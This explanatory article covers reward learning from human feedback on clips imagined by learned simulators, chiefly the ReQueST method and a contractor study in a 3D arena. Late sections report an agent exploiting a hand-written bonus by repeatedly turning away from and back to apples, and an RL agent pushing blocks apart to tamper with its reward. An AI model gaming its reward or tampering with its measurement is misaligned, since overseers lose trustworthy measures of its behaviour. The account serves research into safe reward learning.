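# Human feedback on trajectories imagined by a learned simulator: cost, reliability and transfer

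## What the user is asked, and where an answer can fail

Human feedback on imagined trajectories is a way to teach a machine what people want without letting it try everything out for real. A program learns from recordings to predict what follows from an action, then produces short clips of behaviour that never took place. A person judges the clips, and the judgements set the machine's goal. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that steers a car in a video game, chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that scores how well things are going.

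Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a rule that assigns rewards. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, observe that people can write such a rule for the game of Go but struggle to write one for driving a car or controlling a robotic arm. The agent also learns by trial and error, so it finds out that a cliff is dangerous by driving off it. Asking a person for the rewards removes the need for a rule but not the danger. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, point out that under earlier methods the agent had to visit an unsafe state before anyone could give feedback on it. With imagined clips, the user can give that feedback before the agent visits the state.

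### Trajectories, simulators, reward models and planners

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$: the situation at the start, what the agent did, the situation that followed, and so on. In many of the experiments a state is a picture, so a stretch of trajectory plays as a short video. A learned simulator, which papers also call a world model or a dynamics model, takes the present state and an action and predicts the next state. Reddy and colleagues write the probability of a whole trajectory as a chain of such predictions:

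$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

Each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so a small mistake at step 3 is still present at step 30 and may have grown. A survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, lists such compounding errors and transfer from the simulator to the real world among the field's persistent challenges.

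The user cannot score every state the agent will consider, so a reward model, a neural network trained on the user's answers, predicts the reward for states and clips that nobody has judged.

Model predictive control is a common way to choose actions with the two learned models. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the planner draws 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long, starting from the agent's current position. The simulator predicts the pictures that each sequence would lead to, the reward model scores every picture, and the planner adds up the scores, giving later ones slightly less weight. The planner picks the sequence with the highest total, carries out its first 50 actions in the real environment, and plans again from where the agent has ended up. An error in either model can therefore change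 any of the agent's decisions.

### Three ways to ask about one clip

A query is one request for a judgement about a clip, such as one in which a robot arm lifts a cup from a shelf, swings it over a stone floor and sets it down on a table.

In the simplest query, the user labels each step of the clip as good, unsafe or neutral, the scheme that Reddy and colleagues adopted for their method, ReQueST. Most of the cup's movement is neutral, setting it down is good, and tilting it out of the gripper is unsafe. The designer assigns a reward to each class; in a car racing game, Reddy and colleagues used 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. If the reward model gives a new step a 0.7 chance of being good, 0.1 of being unsafe and 0.2 of being neutral, the step's predicted reward is 7 − 0.1 + 0 = 6.9.

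Alternatively, the user can draw a curve. Rahtz and colleagues had people use a mouse to sketch the reward at each moment of a 50-frame clip as a line between −1 and 1. For the cup, the line would climb as the arm nears the table and dip where the cup tilts. A curve can give a slight wobble and a near-drop different values, where a label would put them in the same category.

For a preference, the user sees a second clip, perhaps of the same arm carrying the same cup more slowly, and picks the better of the two. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected preferences between clips of one to two seconds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, though their clips showed behaviour the agent had actually carried out in games and physics simulations. They also let users mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and left the incomparable pairs out of the training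 data.

Comparisons contain no numbers, so something has to convert them. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise results. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and $R_B$ likewise for clip B. The predicted probability that the user prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the slow carry a total of 2 and the fast carry a total of 1. The formula then gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), about 0.73, that the user chooses the slow carry. If the user chooses it, the training penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the user chooses the fast carry, the penalty is 1.31, and training adjusts the two totals to reduce it. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Elo ratings in chess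 work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

People sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the user answers at random. This lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71 and, more importantly, caps it at 0.95 however wide the gap. Neither version of the formula accounts for the chance that the clip itself is false.

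### What it would mean for an answer to be reliable

The assumption under test appears most plainly in the problem statement of *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method called DROPJ. The paper assumes a user who understands the environment reasonably well, can answer queries offline about clips from a learned simulator, and is expensive to ask. "Offline" means that the user judges finished clips and does not have to supervise the agent while it acts.

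Reddy and colleagues assume that the user knows the rewards and the unsafe states, but they doubt that a user could meaningfully evaluate an agent that manages a public transit system or a long course of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues assume only that a person can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one, and they expect that future systems may find ways of tampering that no human can recognise. Both concerns are about the user's understanding, but a video of a kitchen can also mislead users who understand kitchens well.

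So "reliable" needs taking apart, because it can mean at least three things.

An answer is repeatable if the same user gives it again when shown the same clip a week later. This is easy to check. Asking a second person is a slightly different test, because two careful people can disagree when their tastes differ.

An answer may be right about what the clip shows, as when the user marks a step unsafe and the picture shows a cup slipping. Checking this takes someone who knows the correct answer for those pictures. Some experiments replace the person with a simulated user, a program that answers from a known reward function. Its answers are correct in this sense without anyone having to check them, but they don't show whether a person would have answered correctly.

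An answer may also be right about what would really happen, meaning that if the robot had carried out those actions, the outcome would have deserved the same judgement. The direct test is to carry out the actions, which the method exists to avoid. As a partial substitute, Rahtz and colleagues hold back some real recordings, feed the opening picture and the recorded actions into the simulator, and compare the prediction with what happened. This works only for actions somebody has already taken, and people who are recording safe behaviour seldom take dangerous ones.

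The first meaning is easy to confuse with the last. Slips are more or less random, so asking more questions averages them out, and the 10% allowance handles much of what remains. Simulator error does not average out, because a thousand careful users who see the same false clip may well give the same answer, and their agreement will make the feedback look good even though the clip is false.

### Where the clip itself goes wrong

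Sometimes the user cannot tell what a clip shows. When Reddy and colleagues optimised clips from the car racing game to be as informative as possible, the results were incomprehensible. They got more legible clips by starting each one from a real recorded picture and changing how they represented the steps that followed. An unreadable clip is probably the least harmful failure, because the user notices it. Kazantzidis and colleagues provide a button for skipping such queries, but each skipped query wastes time and leaves a gap in the data. These gaps may not be random. If pictures break up most in situations with few recordings, the reward model will lack answers about the rarest situations.

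A clip can also be easy to follow but physically impossible, as when the gripper opens and the cup stays hanging in the air. A user who knows kitchens will notice the error, but is asked only which clip is better. Without an option to skip, the user has to judge the floating cup anyway, and could reasonably answer that the cup is fine. How much harm this does depends on the reward model's input. The reward model in Rahtz and colleagues scores single images, and an intact cup on the table is good however it got there. A reward model that also scores actions might learn that letting go of the cup is harmless.

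In the remaining kind of failure, the clip looks plausible but does not show what the actions would really cause, and the user cannot detect the error. Rahtz and colleagues encountered a small case of this. Their arena contained red blocks that the agent had to avoid touching, and when the blocks were out of view in the opening picture, the simulator put them in arbitrary places. A viewer who saw a block by the left wall could not tell that it was really on the right. To remedy this, the researchers restricted where the agent could start, so that the blocks came into view immediately.

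The same paper states that vetting an agent entirely inside the simulator would require predictions that stay coherent for a whole episode and closely match the real environment. It reports that its own simulators did not meet these criteria. A user can judge coherence by watching the clip, but to judge whether the clip matches the real environment, they can compare it only with whatever experience they have.

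### A worked example: two ways to grip a cup

Suppose the robot can carry the cup with a fast grip or a slow one. An intact cup is worth +1 and a broken cup −5, so a grip's value is its chance of delivering the cup intact minus five times its chance of breaking it. In the simulator, the fast grip has a 0.95 chance of delivering the cup intact, but the real chance is 0.60. For the slow grip, the simulated and real chances are both 0.90.

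| Grip | Imagined chance intact | Real chance intact | Imagined value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 | 0.60 − 2.00 = −1.40 |
| Slow | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |

The user watches clips of both grips and labels every intact cup +1 and every broken cup −5. All the labels are correct, and the reward model learns them perfectly. The planner predicts an average reward per cup of 0.70 for the fast grip and 0.40 for the slow grip, so it chooses the fast one. The fast grip actually averages −1.40 per cup, while the slow grip would have averaged 0.40.

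The simulator's error is in how often cups survive fast grips. A viewer can't spot it in any single clip, because cups usually do survive them, and none of the three query types covers frequency. A user who watched twenty fast clips and saw one breakage might feel that one was too few, but the interface provides no way to report this.

The most likely reason for a simulator to be this wrong is poor coverage, meaning that the recordings contain too little of the relevant behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues discuss a very similar object, a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, as a hard case for their method, because safe states turn unsafe almost instantly and there are hardly any near-unsafe states to learn from. They suggest that in some cases one might train the simulator on dropped plastic cups and hope that it generalises. A simulator trained this way could easily make fast grips look safer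 than they are.

A grip with chance $p$ of success is worth $6p - 5$, which equals the slow grip's 0.40 at $p = 0.90$. An error in the simulator's estimate of $p$ therefore leads to the wrong choice only when the imagined and real chances lie on opposite sides of 0.90. Had the fast grip's real chance been 0.92, the simulator would still have been wrong, but the planner would have chosen correctly. A planner that picks the best of many imagined outcomes will tend to favour actions whose results the simulator overrates, a tendency known as model exploitation, so these wrong choices are not just bad luck. Replanning does not help much here, because it corrects the agent's estimate of where it is, but the next plan uses the same 0.95 and the cup has already fallen.

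Asking for preferences would not solve the robot's problem either. Suppose a user who cares only whether the cup survives compares a random fast clip with a random slow one. In the simulator, the fast grip wins 9.5% of these pairs, loses 4.5% and ties in the rest, so it wins about 68% of the pairs that differ. With real outcomes, it would win 6% and lose 36%, or about 14% of the pairs that differ. A reward model that scores the grip, and not the state of the cup, would learn from the user's honest answers that fast is better, and so would reproduce the simulator's error.

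A few real trials would settle whether the fast grip works 95% of the time. If it did, five carries in a row would succeed with probability 0.77. At the true rate, that probability is 0.08, and five trials break two cups on average. Breaking two cups is an acceptable loss, but harming patients or passengers is not, so it matters a great deal how much a user can tell from clips alone.

### What the answers cost

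The cost of teaching an agent this way has three parts:

$$C = D + G + n\,t$$

Here $D$ is the cost of the real trajectories, including any accidents during recording, $G$ is the computing needed to train the simulator, $n$ is the number of queries, and $t$ is the user's time per query, including any time spent waiting for the machine to compose a clip.

The time per query varies a lot with the type of query. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured 1.66 seconds per label, but a 50-step clip needs 49 labels, which take about 81 seconds. Rahtz and colleagues put the time to draw a curve for a clip of that length at about 90 seconds, although their totals of 700 curves in 10 person-hours work out to about 51 seconds each. A comparison took 3 to 5 seconds in Christiano and colleagues' experiments and about 7 in those of Kazantzidis and colleagues, but it gives one answer for two clips, while a curve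 gives a value for every frame. The clips and the people also differed between studies, so these figures are useful as orders of magnitude but not for ranking the query types.

In Rahtz and colleagues' experiment, the user's answers, given as curves, took 10 person-hours, while recording the real trajectories took 160 person-hours and training a simulator took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. The recording and training are easier to justify because, as Reddy and colleagues note, one simulator can serve any number of future tasks. Reuse also spreads the harm from any unsafe states in the recordings across those tasks. Each new task requires only the answering time, $n\,t$, and retraining the reward model, which took Rahtz and colleagues about an hour on a single processor. If ten tasks each needed as many curves as the first, the human time would average 26 hours per task instead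 of 170.

That arithmetic holds as long as the environment doesn't change and the recordings cover what the new task requires. Rahtz and colleagues trained six simulators for six variants of their arena, which differed in size and type of hazard.

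## ReQueST with simulated users: informative and realistic queries

A learned simulator can generate a clip of a crash as easily as a clip of careful driving, so a designer who has one can ask the user about almost anything. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) composes every clip from scratch so that the user's answer teaches the reward model as much as possible. Reddy and colleagues presented the method in 2020 at ICML, a machine learning conference, and tested it with programs in place of people. A clip can be very informative to a reward model but unrecognisable, and their most useful experiment varies how much informativeness is given up for realism.

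### From recordings to a deployed agent

The method starts with recordings of the environment, which can show random behaviour or an expert's safe demonstrations. It uses them to train the simulator and a generative model that produces plausible starting states, then repeats the remaining steps in a loop.

1. An optimiser composes clips, each of which scores as high as possible on one of four measures.
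2. The user labels every step of each clip as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. The labels train an ensemble of reward models, several networks that learn separately and whose predictions the method averages.
4. The retrained ensemble changes which clips are informative, so the optimiser composes new ones.

Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent enters the real environment and picks its actions by model predictive control.

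The user can be satisfied before anyone has watched the agent act, because some of the clips show the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. These clips preview what the agent will try to do, though their accuracy depends on the simulator.

### The exchange rate between informative and realistic

Each clip is the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

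Here $J(\tau)$ is one of the four measures, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the generative model and the simulator, and $\lambda$ is a number the designer chooses to set how much $\log p(\tau)$ counts relative to $J(\tau)$. Suppose a clip of a car sliding across empty white space has $J = 5$ and $\log p = -20$, while a clip of a car running onto the grass has $J = 3$ and $\log p = -8$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 3.0 and 2.2, so the user sees the white-space clip. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they are −5 and −1, so the user sees the grass clip. The choice changes at $\lambda = 1/6$, where the two totals are equal.

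At $\lambda = 0$, the optimiser can join any states into a clip, even if one could not lead to the next. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, the clip has to follow the simulator's dynamics.

"Realistic" has a narrow meaning in this formula, namely probable according to the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that cups nearly always survive a fast grip, a clip of a cup breaking scores badly for realism although it is true to life. Raising $\lambda$ removes the clips to which the simulator gives a low probability and leaves its confident mistakes alone. (The later method Sim-OPRL adds pessimism about the simulator to the choice of queries.)

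### Four kinds of clip

On their project page, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show the queries that the four measures produce in Car Racing, a video game seen from above, when $\lambda$ is set to favour realism.

| The clip maximises | What it should expose | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | States where a label would settle the most | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
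| Predicted reward | Behaviour that scores well but that the user does not want | Drives down the road and takes a turn |
| The negative of predicted reward | Unsafe states | Leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Novelty | States unlike those the user has labelled | Stays still |

Disagreement between networks is a better guide to which steps to label than plain uncertainty. If one network gives a step a 0.9 chance of being unsafe and another gives it 0.1, a label will show that one of them is badly wrong. If both give 0.5, the average is the same, but the step may really be equally likely to be safe or unsafe. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a paper on robots that learn a reward from people's choices, defines the value of a question as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the two networks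 that disagree score 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, and the two that both give 0.5 score 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. This formula favours questions that people can answer easily, but it estimates the person's uncertainty from the rewards of the options, so it doesn't account for pictures too blurred to read.

The reward-maximising clips are meant to reveal reward hacking before the agent can do it. If the early labels led the reward model to score grey images highly, for example, the optimiser would produce the greyest clip it could, perhaps of a car circling on one stretch of tarmac. The user would label this clip "neutral", which would correct the score. The reward-minimising clips supply examples of crashes, which are missing from recordings of careful drivers.

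Novelty covers a gap in the other three. Networks trained on the same labels can agree and still be wrong about places where there are no labels, so a search for disagreement may miss such places. The car that stays still is presumably novel because the other clips show it moving. Each of the four is needed somewhere. Summarising the team's tests of leaving out different kinds of clip, Leike and Reddy reported that the value of each kind depended on the domain and on how many labels the reward model already had.

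### Digits, a square with a trap, and a racing car

The simplest of the three test domains is handwritten digit classification. It tests the choice of queries without requiring any prediction of motion. The generator's training data already contained the test digits. Real applications cannot rely on this, because the most important states may not appear in any recording.

The second domain is navigation in a flat square, where an agent has to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The researchers deliberately started training episodes in the lower left corner, at (0, 0), and test episodes in the upper right, at (1, 1), close to the trap. The baselines, which the team adapted from earlier work, used labels on trajectories from the training environment. An agent that starts at (0, 0) soon finds the goal and has no reason to keep exploring, so its trajectories provide little information about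 the far corner. ReQueST generated queries in and around the trap without the agent having to go there.

ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, and its agent's crash rate fell from about 90% to nearly zero as labels were added. The baselines' agents crashed 75% of the time and never reached the goal. Leike and Reddy explain that the baselines' reward models failed to detect the trap and extrapolated the goal region wrongly, which would leave an agent with little incentive to head for the real goal. Even with a crash rate near zero, ReQueST's agent succeeded in only about 60 to 80% of episodes.

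These are the paper's most striking numbers, but they involve no learned simulator. In navigation, the researchers wrote the rules of motion by hand and each query was a single step, so there were no simulator errors to mislead anyone or to compound over successive predictions. The result is good evidence that well-chosen queries can teach a reward model about a danger the agent has never met. It does not show whether answers about a faulty simulator's clips hold in the real environment.

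Car Racing comes closer to addressing that question. The agent has to cover as many patches of road as possible and keep off the grass, and its states are images. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can redraw the image, and a second network predicts how those numbers change from one step to the next. Leike and Reddy plot a reward that peaks near 1,700 for ReQueST and stays under 1,000 for the baselines. They also concede that all their domains have relatively simple dynamics, and that the two models ReQueST needs can be hard to obtain for visual domains with complex dynamics.

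### Opposite settings won in navigation and Car Racing

In navigation, the team tested only the two extremes of $\lambda$, zero and infinity, as a sanity check, and found that unrealistic queries helped. But in Car Racing, queries held to the simulator's own dynamics worked best, and freer optimisation produced incomprehensible clips that the team had to curb.

The shift between training and test explains much of this. The term $\log p(\tau)$ measures how probable a trajectory is in the training environment. If the agent will later meet the same conditions, the probable states are also the important ones, and a large $\lambda$ keeps the queries on states where the answers will be useful. If the conditions change, $p$ no longer matches the probabilities at test time. The test agent starts at (1, 1) and is next to the trap within a few steps, but training trajectories start at (0, 0) and rarely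 get there, so a large $\lambda$ penalises queries about the trap, which are the most important ones to ask.

Queries can also waste a user's labels by being too unrealistic, as an example on the project page shows. When Reddy and colleagues tuned Car Racing towards informative clips, three of the four kinds of clip were more extreme versions of the realistic ones. In the fourth, which maximised novelty, the car no longer stayed still but headed for the edge of the map, where the image is a white void. A user can label the void correctly, but that label won't help train a car that mostly stays on the road.

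The domains also differ in what a state represents, which may matter just as much. In navigation, a state is a position, and the agent could be at any point in the square. The reward depends on the position, so a label for it is correct even if the trajectory that led there is impossible. In Car Racing, a state is a list of numbers that represents an image, and many such lists probably match no image the game could produce. Dropping the realism term therefore opens up useful states in navigation but mostly meaningless ones in Car Racing. Because the domains differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which difference caused the result. Testing several values of $\lambda$ and several sizes of shift within a single domain could separate the two effects.

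Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult in practice. A sweep can find the best value because the researchers can run the agent in the test environment and count its crashes. Someone using the method to avoid real crashes would have to guess, before deployment, how far conditions will differ from the recordings.

### Would a person have understood the question?

A simulated user can't be confused by a blurred clip, so these experiments didn't test how much confusing clips would hurt the results, and nobody measured which clips people could understand. Unrealistic clips did worse in Car Racing even with the simulated user, so the gap would probably have been wider with human users. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later ran ReQueST on human answers alone in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*.

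The problem is older than learned simulators. In theory, an algorithm that can invent its own questions can learn very fast. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, use the example of finding a straight line that divides a plane into two classes. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of labels if the algorithm can invent examples, but only as a power of that number if it must pick them from a fixed pool. As a rough illustration, after 20 labels an error that falls as $1/n$ is 5%, while an error that halves with each label is about one in a million.

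The theory requires someone who can answer the queries. Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, recounts how Baum and Lang tried such an algorithm on handwritten digits in 1992. A person scanned the images between two digits, such as a 4 and a 7, and clicked on the one that seemed to lie at the edge of recognisability. The resulting classifier did worse than three standard algorithms that learned from ordinary labelled digits, and worse than a rule that cut the line between the two examples at its midpoint without using any queries. Many researchers concluded that invented queries were useless in practice.

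Bary disputes the conclusion because finding the boundary between two digits is an unnatural task for anyone, and because the algorithm made no use of additional real examples. In his thesis, Bary proposes letting the algorithm generate only examples that differ slightly from real ones, such as a sentence with one word changed. The thesis proves that even the smallest changes let an algorithm learn some things that it does not learn from real examples alone. Using a large $\lambda$ in ReQueST similarly relies on the hope that questions close to the recordings will still make sense to people, although ReQueST measures closeness by a learned probability.

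Better image generators have changed the results since 1992. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, which Reddy and colleagues cite as an inspiration, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) asked ten people to mark where a row of generated images changed from one class to another. The marks deviated from their average by about one image for house numbers photographed in the street, four for handwritten digits, and nine for a set that turned shoes into handbags. Half of the shoe and handbag rows showed no visible change, which Huijser and van Gemert attribute to a poorly trained generator. They also added noise to marks made by a program. The method lost its advantage over labelling ordinary images at about four images of noise for both kinds of digit and about five for shoes and handbags, well below the nine-image deviation in people's marks for shoes and handbags.

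The same paper compares a human annotator with a program over the first ten questions. Averaged over those rounds, accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower with the human's answers than with the program's for handwritten digits, and 6 points lower for the other two sets. The gap was nearly the same, 4 points and 6, when the questions were about real images, so showing people artificial images doesn't seem to explain it. Huijser and van Gemert suspect that the program did well because it was the same type of classifier as the one being trained. Whatever the cause, a simulated user gives an optimistic estimate of what people's answers would achieve, and the ReQueST results may also be optimistic.

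### What imagined questions gain over real ones

In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues report that when they removed the shift, so that training and test episodes started from the same states, imagined queries did no better than real ones, and sometimes worse. The benefit of imagined queries in these experiments was therefore access to states that the training environment rarely reached. They did not bring the large savings that theory promises for invented examples on simple problems.

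Even without a shift, avoiding real crashes is reason enough to use the method. But the comparison affects how to interpret the navigation result, because the shift that the researchers built to test generalisation is also the condition in which their method can help most.

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), an outside group, re-implemented ReQueST as a baseline in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*. In their task, an agent watches one demonstration of someone arranging objects and must then reach the same goal in new surroundings. They gave ReQueST the true simulator and one-step queries, and report that their own method generalised better and needed fewer questions. Their method can infer, for instance, that only the distance between two shapes matters, then rotate the pair in any direction and add the result to its training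 data without another query. Since the true simulator ruled out simulator errors, the gap most likely reflects how much each method learns from a single answer.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, object that ReQueST needs a label for every state in a clip, which they consider much more burdensome than choosing between two whole clips. Their alternative, MoP-RL, collects preferences between imagined clips that the planner has already generated while searching for good actions, so the queries require no extra optimisation. It keeps clips from every round of the search, because those from the last round are so similar that people's choices between them would be unreliable.

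Reusing a simulator spreads the cost of building it over many tasks, and Liu and colleagues would also spread it over many users, each with their own reward function. The cost argument is sound, but the experiment on $\lambda$ points to a difficulty. A new task or user may require feedback on states that the old recordings seldom contain. This is a kind of shift, and less realistic queries helped under shift, but the simulator has the least data to support its predictions for those queries. This did no harm in navigation because the rules of motion were exact. A learned simulator of a kitchen would be least reliable for the queries that a new task or user most needed.

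No choice of $\lambda$ helps when a task is too long and complex for the user to judge, as with the transit system that Reddy and colleagues mention. Shorter clips would be easier to judge, but they can miss problems that appear later, such as those of a bad timetable that looks fine for the first hour.

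## Contractors judging a learned 3D simulator

In the first ReQueST experiments, a program answered every query. Rahtz and colleagues were the first to run the method on human data. Twenty contractors recorded the trajectories that trained the simulator, and contractors also judged its clips. In a blog post, Rahtz and colleagues conclude that ReQueST works even when all the feedback comes from real people, and their agent's results largely support this. But their appendices describe faulty clips, sketches that needed correcting and checks that didn't work, and these problems matter more for deciding how far to rely on a user's answers.

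### Apples, a cliff and two red blocks

The agent moves around a small 3D arena, which it views in first person, and eats apples by getting close to them. Two apples lie in the open. A third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode lasts up to 900 steps, about 15 seconds of play, and ends early if the agent eats the apple behind the gate. The starting position, the places of the two open apples and the colours of the walls and floor vary between episodes.

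In the cliff-edge variant, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off, which counts as unsafe and ends the episode. The dangerous-blocks variant has two red blocks, and touching either is unsafe. The distance between them sets the reward that an ordinary learning agent receives. A distance of about one metre means a reward of 0, and to give a reward of $r$, the environment moves one block $r$ metres further away. If the agent bumps into that block, the environment puts it back on the next step, but if the agent moves the other block, its rewards are wrong for the rest of the episode.

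The blocks represent tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that measures its performance instead of doing the task. The contractors did not have to recognise tampering, because they were instructed to give the lowest score whenever the agent came close to a red block. For them, a block was a visible hazard like the cliff. The assumption that the user understands the domain was easily met here because anyone can recognise an apple or a cliff.

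Each variant came in three sizes. The apples were always the same distance from the agent's starting area, so in a larger arena the hazards were further from the agent's route and easier to avoid.

### Recording the arena

The contractors spent eight hours each recording, 160 person-hours in total, and produced 15,000 trajectories. That is one for every 38 seconds of work, although a trajectory lasts at most about 15 seconds. They were told to explore and not just eat apples, to visit every part of the arena, to look at things from many angles and distances, and to stay away from the hazard. The work was dull, and some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line. The researchers looked for such recordings by counting how often the actions changed.

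The simulator that learned from these recordings had 50 million parameters and produced colour pictures of 96 × 72 pixels. Training reduced the squared difference between predicted and recorded pixels, for predictions up to 150 steps ahead. Training on this error tends to produce blurry pictures, because if an apple might be on the left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error shows a faint apple in both places.

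The error was about twice as large on held-out recordings as on those used for training. In a separate test with computer-generated recordings, the improvement from more data levelled off at around 100,000 trajectories, and the resulting simulator still had visible faults. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the network's design was the main limit.

Simulators have improved much since then. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents a simulator of the video game Minecraft with 40 times as many parameters and 33 times as many pixels. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, although inventory items sometimes changed or became unclear. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released in October 2026, can keep a photorealistic scene consistent for up to two minutes (The Indian Express, *What is Genie 4, Google's new world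 model*), but details can still drift in longer simulations (The Free Press Journal, *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*). Clips as poor as the ones the contractors saw should therefore be rarer now, but a faulty clip affects a user's answers the same way however rare it is.

### Drawing a curve under a clip

Reward sketching comes from robotics. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues asked annotators to watch recordings of a robot arm and draw a curve showing its progress towards a goal, such as stacking a green block on a red one. The video moves backwards and forwards with the cursor, so annotators can replay difficult moments. One person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute. The method suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments.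 Cabi and colleagues expected it to work badly for cyclic movements such as walking, or where speed matters.

Rahtz and colleagues applied it to imagined video. Their contractors drew on a scale from −10 to 10, which became −1 to 1 for training, and followed these rules:

| What the clip shows | Height to draw |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| One or more apples, far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
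| The agent moving closer to it | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The agent too close to the hazard, or falling | −10 |
| A picture too blurry or distorted to read | 0 |

For hazards, contractors had to draw −10 as soon as the agent got too close, even with an apple nearby, and could not use any height between −10 and 0.

The first of two rounds of feedback used 500 clips of random actions. For the second, the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting sketches and optimised another 200 clips, half for high predicted reward and half for low. They dropped the original method's searches for disagreement and novelty. Each clip started from a recorded picture, and the optimiser could change only the actions, so the clips always followed the simulator's dynamics. This is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to infinity in the original method.

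One contractor drew the first 500 sketches in 8 hours, and one contractor drew the second round of 200 in 2 hours. That is about 58 and 36 seconds per sketch, both well below the 90 seconds that Rahtz and colleagues state. Clip length may explain some of the difference between the rounds, since the first produced about 40 reward values per sketch and the second 25 (the nominal length was 50 frames), but it doesn't explain the 90 seconds. A 50-frame clip lasts less than a second at normal speed, so on any of these figures the contractor spent more than 40 times as long on a clip as it would take to play.

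Even so, feedback took little time compared with the recordings, and the researchers could have used less of it, since the agent's performance levelled off at roughly 250 sketches. The 170 hours appear to cover a single arena, in which case six arenas would have taken about 1,000.

### The hand-written bonus

The sketches scored how close an apple was, so the best plan under them was to walk up to an apple and stand there. To get the agent to eat it, Rahtz and colleagues added their own rule: the planner added a bonus of 100 if the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. Eating an apple should produce this pattern because the apple disappears after the agent gets close to it.

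So the agent learned from human feedback how near the apples and hazards were, and a hand-written rule added a bonus to encourage it to eat the apples. The rule was easy to exploit. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that it left the picture, turned back, and repeated this to keep collecting the bonus.

The bonus was also very large compared with the penalties. The planner multiplies the reward at each successive step by another 0.99, so the most that a 100-step plan can lose by staying near a hazard throughout is

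$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1} \approx 63$$

A bonus received after 30 steps is worth $100 \times 0.99^{30}$, or about 74. A plan predicted to reach an apple within 30 steps would therefore win even if it passed close to a hazard on the way. The contractors' instructions put avoiding hazards before eating apples, and their sketches followed that order, but the bonus could reverse it.

### Safer than trial and error

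In the cliff-edge arenas, the ReQueST agent ate about two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate about one and fell off in roughly half of its episodes. The researchers also trained R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the true rewards. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in its best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to.

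Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all caused by contractors' mistakes during recording. The trained agent rarely fell. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent the contractors' mistakes, and they expect that incentives to take care could bring accidents close to zero.

However, R2D2 is easy to beat on safety because it has no mechanism for learning safely. The penalty for a fall was only 1 point, the same size as the reward for an apple, and penalties of 5 and 10 stopped it from learning the task at all. The 3-to-20-fold reduction is therefore an improvement only over plain trial and error. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with an agent that learns a safety constraint would be invaluable.

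In the dangerous-blocks arenas, R2D2 pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward fixed at a high value until the episode ended, whether or not it ate an apple. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task, because its reward model had learned from the contractors' sketches and did not use the distance between the blocks. However, the agent touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the cliff. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this to the smaller arenas, where the blocks are close to the route and hard to avoid. The size of the bonus may also have contributed.

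The type of feedback made a large difference. When contractors used the original labels (good for eating an apple, unsafe for nearing a hazard, neutral otherwise), the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had about 10 examples of the task. With a curve, any clip with an apple in view provides information about the task, because the curve's height depends on the distance to the apple.

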